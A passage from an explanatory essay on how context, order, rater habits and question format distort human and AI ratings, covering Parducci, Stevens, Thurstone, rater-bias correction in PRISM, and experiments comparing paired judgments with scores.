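where R is the item's position between the worst and best items in the set, F is the share of the other items that rank below it, and w is the weight on the range. Experiments usually put w at about one half.

Suppose a rater scores nine answers whose true quality we know on a scale from 0 to 100. One answer has a quality of 50. The table shows its rating in two different batches when w is one half.

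| Batch | Quality of the nine answers | R | F | J | Rating from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50, 70, 90 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 4.75 |
| Mostly strong | 10, 30, 50, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3.25 |

The answer is halfway between the worst and the best in both batches, so R doesn't change. But it is better than six of the other eight answers in the weak batch and only two in the strong one, so its rating is a point and a half lower in the strong batch.

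Ratings order the answers within each batch correctly, because R and F both rise with quality, but comparing ratings across batches can mislead. By the same formula, the answer of quality 65 in the strong batch gets about 4.2, which is lower than the 4.75 that the answer of quality 50 gets in the weak batch. Batch averages also understate the difference in quality. The strong batch is 23 points better on average, but the average ratings are 4.4 and 3.6, a gap half as large as R alone would produce. If people cared only about using the categories equally often, every batch would get the same average rating, regardless of its quality.

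Parducci and Douglas Wedell found in 1986 that the mix of items affected ratings less when people had more categories to choose from. This is a reason to use a finer scale, regardless of how many levels people can tell apart.

People may also judge an item against things that never appeared. In a gambling game that Parducci ran with Herbert Marsh in 1978, people could win up to $200 but lose no more than $100. They called the largest win "very, very satisfying" and the largest loss only "moderately dissatisfying", as if they were comparing it with a $200 loss that never occurred. In 1999 Michael Birnbaum asked one group of people to rate how large the number 9 is, and another group to rate how large 221 is. On average, 9 got the higher rating, probably because people judged it against other small numbers and judged 221 against other three-digit numbers. Showing each rater only one item therefore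 doesn't remove the effect of context, because the rater supplies a context, which may differ from item to item.

### The item just before

The order of items in a batch also affects the numbers people assign. The experiments on absolute identification showed that people's answers drift towards the previous stimulus. When people choose their own numbers, each estimate can also be strongly related to the one before. Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, cite a 1980 analysis of loudness estimates by Baird, Green and Luce. When two successive tones were similar in loudness, the previous estimate explained two-thirds of the variability in the next one. This suggests that a listener who has just called a tone 20, and hears another about as loud, says something near 20 again, even if 20 was a poor estimate. An early mistake can then affect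 several later estimates.

Stewart and his colleagues had people sort ten tones into two categories instead of numbering them. Each tone was 1% higher in frequency than the one before, with the five lowest in category A and the five highest in category B. People classified tone 5, a borderline A, correctly more often when it followed tone 10 than when it followed tone 1, although tone 1 is also in category A. The large jump up from tone 1 made them more likely to switch to B.

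In the numbering task, people's judgments shifted towards the previous item, but in this sorting task they shifted away from it, so no single adjustment could correct both biases. For example, a reviewer who accepts or rejects answers might reject a barely acceptable one because it followed an excellent one, while a reviewer who scores the same two answers might score the second too high.

Stewart and colleagues also calculated how accurately a listener with no lasting sense of pitch could categorize tones. This hypothetical listener remembers only the previous tone and its correct category, and changes category when the next tone is far enough away in pitch. With the best threshold, the listener would be right 85% of the time. A reviewer with no stable standard could therefore still look fairly accurate overall. The mistakes would be concentrated on borderline items, which are usually the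 ones people most need help with.

### The rater's habits

Scale use means a rater's habits with a scale. The two habits that matter most are leniency, which is how high a person's scores are overall, and spread, which is how far apart a person puts good and bad items. For example, if two people have the same opinion of three answers, one might score them 40, 50 and 60 while the other scores them 60, 80 and 100. The second person is more lenient and uses twice the spread.

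These differences can be large. In a study of Chinese paintings, the raters' average scores ran from 2.30 to 3.65. PRISM is a much larger, public set of ratings, in which people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, analysed the scores of 1,394 of these people. The estimates imply that their baselines, the scores they would give to the same middling answer, have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If baselines follow a bell curve, about one person in three is more than 11 points stricter or more generous than average.

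Raj found almost no link between a person's rating habits and characteristics such as age or nationality. Of six characteristics, including age, region, education and politics, only gender had a reliable connection with the baseline, and it explained less than 2% of the variation, so we need a person's own ratings to learn how they use a scale.

### Asking for ratios

One response to these problems is to take away the scale. In magnitude estimation, people assign numbers in proportion to how strong each stimulus seems, with no top, no categories and no labels. Stevens, who had devised the classification of scales into ordinal, interval and ratio, made it the centre of his work on sensation from the 1950s. A typical session goes like this:

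1. The experimenter plays a tone, called the standard, and tells the listener that its loudness is 10.
2. The experimenter plays a different tone. If it seems twice as loud as the standard, the listener should say 20, and if it seems half as loud, 5.
3. The listener judges many more tones in the same way, in random order.
4. The experimenter averages the numbers that different listeners gave to each tone, and plots the averages against the tone's physical intensity.

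In another version there is no standard, so listeners give the first tone any number they like and keep later numbers in proportion to it.

Since the nineteenth century, the accepted account had been Gustav Fechner's, on which sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity. Each doubling of the stimulus would then add the same amount to the sensation. Stevens found that a power law fitted the numbers better:

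ψ = k × I^a

Here ψ is the strength of the sensation, I is the physical intensity, and k depends only on the units. The exponent a differs from one quality to another. Under this law, each doubling of the intensity multiplies the sensation by the same factor, 2^a. The table gives some of the exponents Stevens reported, with the value of 2^a for each.

| Quality | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
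|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.3 times as strong |
| Loudness of a tone | 0.67 | 1.6 times |
| Length of a line | 1 | 2 times |
| Saltiness | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| Heaviness of a lifted weight | 1.45 | 2.7 times |
| Electric shock | 3.5 | 11 times |

The method was attractive because its numbers might form a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. If they did, a person who called one sound 30 and another 10 would be telling us that the first was three times as loud. That is more information than a rating from 1 to 7 gives, and much more than a comparison gives. A method that worked equally well for the quality of essays or chatbot answers would provide nearly all the information a comparison leaves out.

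Stevens also supported the law with cross-modality matching, in which people use no numbers but adjust one quality, such as the brightness of a light, until it seems as strong as another, such as the loudness of a tone. The exponents from magnitude estimation roughly predicted how the two would rise together. But this supports only the ratios between the exponents. If people distort numbers in the same way whatever they are judging, all the exponents could be wrong by the same factor and the matches would still fit.

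### Can we take the numbers literally?

Donald MacKay showed in 1963 how the power law could appear even if Fechner was right. Suppose that the felt strength of a sound of intensity I is a × log I, and that the felt size of a number N is b × log N. If a listener picks the number that feels as large as the sound feels loud, then a × log I = b × log N, so N = I^(a/b). This is a power law, although neither feeling follows one. A good fit to a power law therefore can't show that the numbers are proportional to the sensation. Averaging also hides large differences between the curves of individual listeners.

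The numbers also depend on the range of stimuli. Stewart and colleagues describe experiments by Wendell Garner, published in 1954, in which people heard a reference tone and then judged whether each of six other tones was more or less than half as loud. They couldn't do it, and their judgments depended entirely on which six tones Garner played. If these listeners had a definite sense of "half as loud", the choice of tones shouldn't have mattered so much.

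A similar effect may explain much of the table of exponents. Suppose someone uses numbers from 1 to 30 for any set of stimuli. If the stimuli are lights whose intensities span a factor of 30,000, the exponent is log 30 / log 30,000, or 0.33. If they are electric shocks that span a factor of 2.6, the exponent is about 3.5. People can't tolerate a very wide range of shocks, but the eye can handle an enormous range of light. Robert Teghtsoonian argued in 1971 that the exponents differ mainly because the ranges do. He thought this was because each sense fits its own range into roughly the same span of felt intensity. The British psychologist E. C. Poulton attributed it largely to how people use numbers.

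Poulton collected such effects over two decades, most fully in the 1989 book *Bias in Quantifying Judgments*. Besides using much the same span of numbers for any range, people tend to match the middle of the stimuli to the middle of their responses. They overestimate small stimuli and underestimate large ones because they avoid extreme answers. Once their numbers reach two or three digits, they move up in bigger steps, so the gap between 10 and 20 may represent no more than the gap between 1 and 2. They also carry habits over from earlier parts of an experiment. Several of these effects resemble what Parducci found with fixed categories, so context affects judgments even without those categories.

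In 1996, Louis Narens made a more exact test possible by working out what must be true of people's answers if we are to take their numbers literally. Suppose a listener adjusts a second tone until it seems twice as loud as the first, then a third until it seems three times as loud as the second. If "twice" means 2 and "three times" means 3, the third tone should match the one the listener produces when asked for a tone six times as loud as the first. Wolfgang Ellermeier and Günther Faulhammer tested this kind of prediction in 2000 by having listeners adjust tones, and it clearly failed.

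Narens had also described a weaker condition, that doubling and then tripling should lead to the same tone as tripling and then doubling, even if the listener's "double" isn't a true doubling. This condition held. For illustration, a listener's "twice" might multiply loudness by 1.6 and "three times" by 2.2. Either order then gives about 3.5, but the same listener's "six times" might be 4. People do seem to have consistent ratios of loudness in mind, but the number words they use don't match the true sizes of those ratios. Ragnar Steingrimsson and Duncan Luce later found that a power law described just over half of their listeners and was a fair approximation for the rest. So Stevens was partly right about loudness, but it was a mistake to treat the numbers people gave as the true ratios.

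Stewart and Chater, in *No Unified Scales for Perceptual Magnitudes*, questioned whether there is a single scale of loudness. In their first experiment, 32 students heard a tone in one ear and a hiss in the other, and said which was louder. In the rounds that tested the effect of earlier sounds, both sounds were of medium loudness. Students were more likely to choose the hiss if the previous round had paired a loud hiss with a soft tone, and more likely to choose the tone if it had paired a loud tone with a soft hiss. Each sound seemed closer in loudness to the previous sound of the same type. If people placed both sounds on one scale, the earlier sounds should have influenced the tone and the hiss equally, giving neither an advantage.

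In the second experiment, 20 students numbered eight tones and eight hisses by loudness, with the two kinds mixed together. When the previous sound was of the other kind, their answers drifted less towards it, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 36% to 34%. Stewart and Chater conclude that people use the previous sound as a reference, and that losing this reference reduces accuracy more than escaping its influence improves it.

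A difference of two percentage points is weak support for that conclusion. The effect in the first experiment also largely disappeared when the tone and the hiss swapped ears between rounds, so the researchers placed its source early in the auditory system, far from anything involved in judging an argument or a poem. They also warn that their findings may apply only to qualities that people perceive as fused, such as the pitch and loudness of a tone. Still, if a 20 for a tone and a 20 for a hiss may not stand for the same loudness, we should be at least as careful about treating a 6 for a poem and a 6 for a computer program as equal. The students in the first experiment were comparing two sounds, so their results show that a relative judgment can also depend on the previous item.

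### From loudness to sentences

Linguists tried using magnitude estimation to measure how acceptable a sentence sounds to native speakers, which is much closer to judging the quality of a text. In 1996, Ellen Gurman Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace proposed that speakers give each sentence a number for its acceptability in proportion to that of a reference sentence. They hoped this would record finer differences than a yes-or-no answer or a short scale.

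In 2011, Thomas Weskott and Gisbert Fanselow found that magnitude estimation was no more informative than a 7-point scale or a simple yes or no. In the same year, Jon Sprouse tested Narens's conditions on judgments of how acceptable sentences are. The judgments failed even the weaker condition, the one about order, which loudness judgments had met. It isn't obvious what "twice as acceptable" could mean, or what sentence would have zero acceptability, and the participants apparently had no consistent idea either. They could produce numbers as instructed, but the numbers were not ratios. The quality of a chatbot's answer seems more like the acceptability of a sentence than like loudness, so there is little reason to expect ratio judgments of answers to work better.

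### Correcting for the rater

If we can't stop people from using numbers differently, we may be able to measure how they differ and adjust for it. Raj's method, PEBS (short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), is a recent version of an old statistical idea. Raj first trained a reward model on comparisons from everyone in PRISM, so that it gives each answer a score r. The method then assumes that the rating person j gives to an answer is

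rating = α_j × r + β_j + noise

The offset β_j stands for the person's leniency, and the slope α_j for the person's spread. With a few hundred ratings from each person, we could estimate both by drawing the best straight line through that person's data. But some people in PRISM supplied only six ratings, and six noisy points can produce a wild line. The method therefore moves each person's estimates part of the way towards the average for everyone. The weight on the person's own estimate is

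ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much people truly vary and V is how uncertain this person's estimate is. V shrinks as the ratings accumulate.

Raj's figures for PRISM are about 116 for the variance of the offsets and 23.5 points for the noise in a single rating. If someone's own ratings suggest an offset 20 points below average, how much of that offset the method accepts depends on how many ratings they have given. After six ratings, V is roughly 23.5² / 6, or 92, so ω is about 0.56 and the method treats the person as 11 points stricter than average. After 50 ratings, V is 11 and ω is 0.91, so the method treats them as 18 points stricter.

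To test the method, Raj hid some of each person's ratings and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was 25.5 points out of 100 with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with PEBS, an 8.6% improvement over the single line. Some of the hidden ratings came from the same conversations as the visible ones, which made the task easier. When Raj hid whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.9%. On PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful pieces of text are, the improvement was 9.7%.

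Most of the improvement on PRISM comes from learning each person's leniency, meaning whether they tend to give high or low numbers. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.7%. Much of the offset's contribution remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers.

An error of 23 points is still large. Differences in leniency and spread account for a small part of the gap between a reward model's predictions and people's ratings. The rest comes from some mixture of the model's mistakes, differences in taste, and the other influences on ratings.

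The method needs at least five ratings per person. With three, it did worse than using the same line for everyone, though separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match the shared line. The method also made predictions worse for 28% of people. It pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, so they lose the most individuality, and Raj recommends checking whether they come mainly from underrepresented groups.

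The scores picked the answer that the person preferred in 68.3% of pairs both before and after the correction. This rate couldn't change, because multiplying one person's scores by a positive number and adding a constant keeps them in the same order. The correction could help when comparing scores from different people, though Raj didn't test this use. Reversing it would subtract each rater's offset and divide by the slope, which might put a 5 from a strict rater above a 6 from a generous one.

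Removing all the differences in slope between raters would also remove some real disagreement along with their habits. A person who gives low scores may be strict or may really think the answers are bad, and their line looks the same in both cases. Raj reports that the differences in slope on PRISM mostly reflect differences in what people value, not random noise in their ratings.

This kind of correction removes only one of the four influences, scale use, and only the part of it that is stable and linear. A rater who always sees weak batches will look generous, and the offset will compensate for that, but the correction will be wrong once the batches improve. It also can't undo the curvature that appears when people try to use every category equally often. The influence of the previous item changes from one rating to the next, so a fixed offset and slope can't correct for it, and varying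 the order between raters remains the better remedy.

Anchoring is harder to correct. If every rater sees the same misleading example, all their scores shift together, and a method that relies on differences between raters can't detect the shift. Adjusting for how strongly each person responds to anchors may not work either, because people may have no stable level of susceptibility to measure. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that such measurements have very low reliability in most tasks.

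## Why does comparing two things remove some of the error?

To correct a rater's scores for leniency, we need several ratings from that person and some way to tell a strict habit from a low opinion. A comparison removes leniency without anyone having to estimate it. If one person judges two answers together, their leniency raises both equally, so the difference between the answers stays the same.

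To see how much this can help, we can break a rating into parts:

rating = true quality + leniency + drift + item noise

Drift is a temporary change in the rater's standards during a session, for instance because they are tired or have just read ten bad answers. Item noise is anything that affects only a single rating of a single answer, such as the rater skipping a paragraph or enjoying a joke.

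If Anna rates answer A and Ben rates answer B, the difference between their ratings is

(quality of A − quality of B) + (Anna's leniency − Ben's leniency) + (Anna's drift − Ben's drift) + (noise on A − noise on B)

If Anna judges both answers at one moment, her leniency and drift are the same for both, so they cancel. That leaves

(quality of A − quality of B) + (noise on A − noise on B)

### A worked example

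Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 points on a 7-point scale, and the errors follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1.0 for leniency, 0.5 for drift and 0.5 for item noise. When we subtract one rating from another, the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add.

1. Two people rate one answer each. Each rating has an error variance of 1.0² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5, so the difference has a variance of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.73. The true gap is only 0.29 of that, and A gets the higher rating about 61% of the time.
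2. One person rates the answers on different days. Leniency cancels but drift doesn't, so the variance is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1.0. A comes out ahead about 69% of the time.
3. One person compares the answers at one moment. Only item noise remains, with a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The person picks A about 76% of the time.

To reach 76% with separate raters, we would have to average six people's ratings of A and six other people's ratings of B. We would therefore need twelve ratings to order this pair about as well as one comparison does.

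Leniency is the largest source of error in this example, and comparing helps less when it isn't. Raj estimates that in PRISM the noise in a single rating (23.5 points) is about twice the spread in people's leniency (11 points). For two answers 20 points apart, cancelling leniency would raise accuracy only from 71% to 73%. The real benefit could be larger, because Raj's noise figure includes any drift, which a comparison would also remove.

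### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) gives a more general form of the idea that shared errors cancel. In his account, the same specimen of handwriting seems better to the same person on some occasions than on others. These impressions form a bell curve with centre S and spread σ on a scale of perceived excellence. Someone who compares two specimens has one impression of each and picks the one that seems better.

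Thurstone explained in *Psychophysical Analysis* how this produces mistakes. If the two curves overlap, the better specimen will sometimes seem unusually poor while the worse one seems unusually good, and the person will pick the wrong one, perhaps confidently.

Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, gives the general form of the law as

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the share of choices that go to the first specimen, converted into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 76% becomes about 0.71, and 84% becomes about 1. The expression under the root is the variance of the difference between the two impressions, and r is the correlation between their errors.

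A positive r means the two errors tend to go in the same direction. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as a little better than usual. The formula subtracts this shared error, so a higher r means a smaller variance of the difference, and the choice depends more on the specimens. In the worked example, leniency and drift account for 1.25 of each rating's variance of 1.5. When one person judges both answers together, r is 1.25 / 1.5, or about 0.83, and the variance of the difference is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × (1.25 / 1.5) × 1.5 = 0.5, as before. Two separate raters share no error, so r is 0 and the variance is 3.0.

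Contrast has the opposite effect, because a specimen that happens to look unusually fine may make its neighbour look worse. This makes r negative and increases the variance. If the item noise in the example had a correlation of −0.2, accuracy would fall from 76% to 74%. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for things as complex as handwriting, and usually simplified the law by setting r to zero.

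Half a century later, Andrich gave a better reason for that simplification in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*. Andrich wrote the judge's mood as a separate term and showed that it cancels in a paired comparison, so the remaining errors are uncorrelated. The variance is the same whether we remove the mood first or keep it and allow for the correlation.

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment places things on a scale using only comparisons, even for qualities such as excellence that have no physical measure. His paper doesn't test comparisons against ratings. Thurstone stressed that the law uses the proportion of judgments that agree, not the proportion that are correct, because there is no outside standard for which specimen is better. The law can therefore describe how consistent judgments are, but it can't establish that they are valid.

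Later writers have credited the law with more than this. Xi, Capak and colleagues write in *Comparative Separation* (2026) that it "established" that people are more reliable when they compare than when they rate. *Comparative judgement in education research* cites Thurstone's 1927 work for the assumption that people are consistent in relative judgments and inconsistent in absolute ones. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) objects that education researchers rarely support this claim except by citing Thurstone or the psychologist Donald Laming. Laming argued that people are better at comparing, but he didn't think they were good at either kind of judgment, and he wanted examinations to use only questions that examiners could mark objectively.

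### How much of the gain comes from the question?

Anna's leniency and drift also cancel if she scores both answers in one sitting and we subtract one score from the other. On a fine enough scale, her scores would order the pair correctly 76% of the time. The whole improvement from 61% to 76% in the example therefore comes from having one person judge both answers in one sitting. If an experiment tested one person's comparisons against ratings from different people, this improvement would wrongly appear to come from asking for a comparison instead of ratings.

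We can remove leniency from yes-or-no verdicts in the same way. Andrich derived the result for people who agree or disagree with statements, and the same algebra applies to raters who pass or fail answers. For example, a lenient rater might pass A 80% of the time and B 67% of the time, while a strict rater passes A 33% of the time and B 20%. For both raters, the odds of passing A are twice the odds of passing B. If we count only the occasions when a rater passes one answer and fails the other, both raters pass A two times out of three. But each rater gives both answers the same verdict 60% of the time, and those verdicts provide no information about the answers' order.

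Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, note that examiner training, mark schemes and the adjustment of marks also aim to cancel examiners' biases. Comparisons have a practical advantage because the same person always judges both items together. A project that collects ratings has to arrange this, and many don't.

### No standard to remember and no number to choose

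Comparing may also reduce errors unrelated to leniency. To rate an answer, a person has to judge it against a standard and turn that judgment into a number. Each step can add error, even when one person does all the rating.

To check whether an A from one British exam board was worth as much as an A from another, examiners used to keep their own board's standard in mind and judge whether scripts from other boards were above it, below it or level with it. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) explains that this relied on examiners having the same internal standard. Partly because of this problem, the boards changed to the method described in *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system* (Pollitt and Elliott, 2003), in which examiners compare one script directly with another. An examiner with a demanding idea of an A might place both scripts below it, and a more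 relaxed one might place both above it, but they can still agree on which is better.

Rounding an impression to a whole number also loses information. If two answers strike Anna as a 4.6 and a 5.3, she gives both a 5. In the worked example, if she scores both answers in one sitting using whole numbers, she will put them in the right order about 50% of the time, tie them 40% of the time and reverse them 10% of the time. These figures assume that an answer's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers. If she breaks ties by flipping a coin, she will get the order right 70% of the time, compared with 76% if she compares the answers directly.

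In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) converted the scores one person gave to successive items into orderings, and found more errors in them than when other people compared the items directly. Leniency can't easily explain this, because the two scores being compared came from the same person. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. But people might form the same impressions in both tasks and lose accuracy only when they turn those impressions into numbers. Tied scores also counted as half an error, so rounding could account for some of the difference.

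Judges may still need a standard when they compare long texts. Bramley points out that Thurstone's judges could see two handwriting specimens at once, whereas an examiner has to remember the first script while reading the second. Some examiners may think of the first as "a good A" and compare the second with that label. Allowing ties introduces another personal standard, because judges differ in how close two things must be before they call them equal. The exam boards didn't allow ties in their studies, and in some they told judges to toss a coin if they couldn't decide.

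### The errors that remain

Item noise doesn't cancel, and it matters most when the two items are close in quality. The table shows how often each method ranks the better answer first, using the same standard deviations as the worked example.

| True gap in points | Two raters, one answer each | One rater, different days | One rater comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
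| 1.0 | 72% | 84% | 92% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Comparing is hardly better than tossing a coin when the gap is 0.1, and even separate raters are usually right when the gap is 2. The method matters most for gaps between these, so the measured advantage of comparing depends on which pairs the experimenter chooses.

Comparing two items also doesn't remove the effect of a personal taste for one of them. If Anna loves puns and only answer A contains one, her taste raises her rating of A but not of B. Asking her again won't help, but asking other people will, unless they share her taste.

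Comparing answers can make a shared bias more harmful. Suppose answer A is truly better than answer B by 0.5 points, but B is longer and every rater adds 0.8 points for length. On average, A now seems worse by 0.3. Raters who score the answers separately would still put A first 43% of the time, because their errors are large enough to hide some of the bias. Raters who compare the answers directly would agree with each other more, but would pick the better answer only 34% of the time.

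### Order and position

Comparisons also introduce their own error, because people may favour an item for where or when it appears. Fechner noticed in 1860 that when people compare two equal stimuli one after the other, they tend to judge one as greater. The psychologist Hellström presented people with two colour patterns or two jingles in succession, asked which they preferred, and found that the second influenced their choice more than the first.

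In Hellström's model, people's impressions move towards a background level, and with these patterns and jingles the first impression moved further than the second. Suppose the background is 3 and both items deserve a 5. If the first impression ends up at 70% of its original distance from the background and the second at 90%, the impressions are 4.4 and 4.8, so the second item wins. If both items deserve a 1, the impressions are 1.6 and 1.2, so the first wins. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on how good the two items are.

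AI judges have position biases too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, showed them each pair of answers in both orders. In 15.0% of comparisons the judges chose whichever answer came first both times, and in 4.2% they chose whichever came second both times. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found the opposite tendency in three other AI judges, one of which picked the second answer more than 60% of the time. People who judged answers in random order picked the second almost exactly half the time, so they had no bias on average, although some may have favoured the first answer and others the second.

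Randomising the order stops position from consistently favouring one item, but the bias becomes extra noise. If the first position is worth 0.4 points in the worked example, a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 56% of the time when it comes second. Random order gives an average of 73%, compared with 76% for a judge with no position bias.

A strong position bias can also make a clear preference look weak. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analysed runs in which AI models chose between two texts and saw every pair in both orders. Position decided 40% of the items in the median run and 84% in the worst. Suppose position decides 40% of a judge's choices, and the judge prefers one kind of text in 80% of the rest. That kind will win only 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the first text will split its choices evenly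 between the two kinds, as if it had no preference. Showing each pair in both orders and counting how often the two verdicts match distinguishes these cases, but requires twice as many judgments.

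## How large is the gain in experiments, and does comparing cause it?

In the worked example, comparing raised accuracy from 61% to 76%, but those figures depend on error sizes chosen for illustration. To measure the gain in practice, researchers must give people both tasks and check the results against an independent standard, such as a known answer. To find out whether comparing causes the gain, they must also keep everything else about the two tasks the same, which few experiments do.

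### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They randomly assigned each participant either to give every item a number or to see the items in pairs and pick the one in each pair that deserved the larger number.

Five of the tasks had right answers. People judged how much of a box a circle filled, how many words in a paragraph were misspelled, how old people in photographs were, how far apart American cities were, and how high a piano note was. The other two tasks, judging how good advertising taglines were and how relevant images were to a search for "Internet", had no right answers, so the researchers counted how often people disagreed. For people who gave scores, an error in the table is two successive scores in the wrong order, and a tie counts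 as half an error.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
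| Search results (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing did better than scoring on all seven tasks, but the gain ranged from 2 percentage points for taglines to 29 for city distances, where people's estimates ordered the pairs barely better than chance. Taglines and search results, the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers, had two of the three smallest gains. Scoring took between 1.4 and 3.6 times as long as comparing.

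Comparing items can give a more reliable order than scoring them if having to produce a number adds error, because any order we derive from the scores will contain that error too. Without that added error, scores should give us everything comparisons do and more, since we can turn them into an order but can't recover them from one.

Comparisons can produce fewer errors per judgment and still give worse final estimates, because each one carries so little information. Shah and colleagues therefore tested the final estimates on three tasks. For each task, they drew five people at random from each group, used their answers to estimate the true values, and repeated this 100 times. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes it was 0.444 and 0.508, and for spelling mistakes it was nearly equal, at 0.358 and 0.350. Comparisons ordered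 the items more accurately on all three tasks.

This test slightly favored comparisons. Before measuring the errors, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, as if the smallest and largest values were already known. Comparisons can't supply that range, though scores can, at least roughly.

Shah and colleagues also worked out how the error should shrink as judgments accumulate. With scores, the expected squared error for each item is

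d × σ² / n

where d is the number of items, n is the total number of scores, and σ is the noise in one score. With 10 items, 100 scores and noise of 20 points, it is 10 × 400 / 100 = 40, or a typical error of about 6 points. The error with comparisons also grows with d and shrinks with n in the same way, although it has its own noise and an extra factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Collecting more judgments of both kinds therefore doesn't change which method is better. What matters is how much less noisy the comparisons are. The proof leaves the extra factor so uncertain that it can't say how much is enough, so the researchers advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

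### Agreement without right answers

Where there is no right answer, researchers usually measure agreement, which also tends to be higher for comparisons. In the study of Chinese paintings, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports higher agreement when people compared how well captions fitted images than when they rated the fit. The researchers turned each person's ratings into comparisons and left out pairs with equal ratings, so ties on a coarse scale can't explain the difference. But in one comparison task most people agreed completely, which suggests that many pairs were easy.

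Such tests are difficult to make fair because people who score and compare the same items may remember their earlier decisions. *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025), on how people estimate the effort software tasks will need, describes two experiments that avoid this problem. In one, the same people scored some items and compared others. In the other, one group scored the items and another group compared them. The paper warns that neither is a like-for-like test, since either the items or the people differ.

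### Lawyers with and without a checklist

In a recent study, Yang and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers judge legal work written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. The work covered 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a legal brief. The researchers told the model to make its answers "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision and completeness, so the answers had an intended order that didn't depend on either method of judging.

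The lawyers alternated between methods. On one task, a lawyer scored three answers, one from each level, against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. On the next, the lawyer saw three answers in pairs and chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers pooled the judgments for each task and measured how well the resulting order matched the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores.

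These averages make the difference look larger than it is for any one judgment. With only three levels, a task scores 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 if the order is worse. An average of 0.908 is about what we would see if 25 tasks had the right order and the other five had one such swap.

Individual comparisons favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, a gain of about 13 percentage points per judgment (95% confidence interval 7 to 19). Pooling judgments widens this gap. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each of 17 lawyers has a 66.9% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, and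 a rubric score took 4.73.

But the two methods also differed in what the lawyers judged. A lawyer who compared gave an overall opinion, while a lawyer who scored worked through a list of criteria, 26 of them on one task. On individual criteria, answers from different levels got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. If a rubric doesn't cover what makes one answer better than another, even a perfectly consistent lawyer can't use it to rank them, and adding lawyers won't help. Isolating the effect of comparing would require some lawyers to give each answer an overall score.

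All eight AI models the researchers tried also judged better when they compared answers. Penalty points partly explain GPT-5.4's weaker results with the rubric. Better answers earned more points but also lost more, and the rubric scores matched the intended order much more closely once the researchers ignored the deductions. Ignoring them made little difference to the lawyers' results.

Length also complicates the result, because the higher-quality answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. To test the effect of length, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a version longer than the excellent one. The lawyers then chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

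If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length in the original pairs is half of that fall, or 13.3 points. The excellent answers were 20.3 points above chance, so about two-thirds of their advantage would be associated with length, and they would win about 57% of the time against answers of equal length. This may not be a bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of what matters, and the new versions may have improved in other ways. All 300 judgments were comparisons, so we can't tell from them how much length influenced the rubric scores.

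### Making comparisons out of marks

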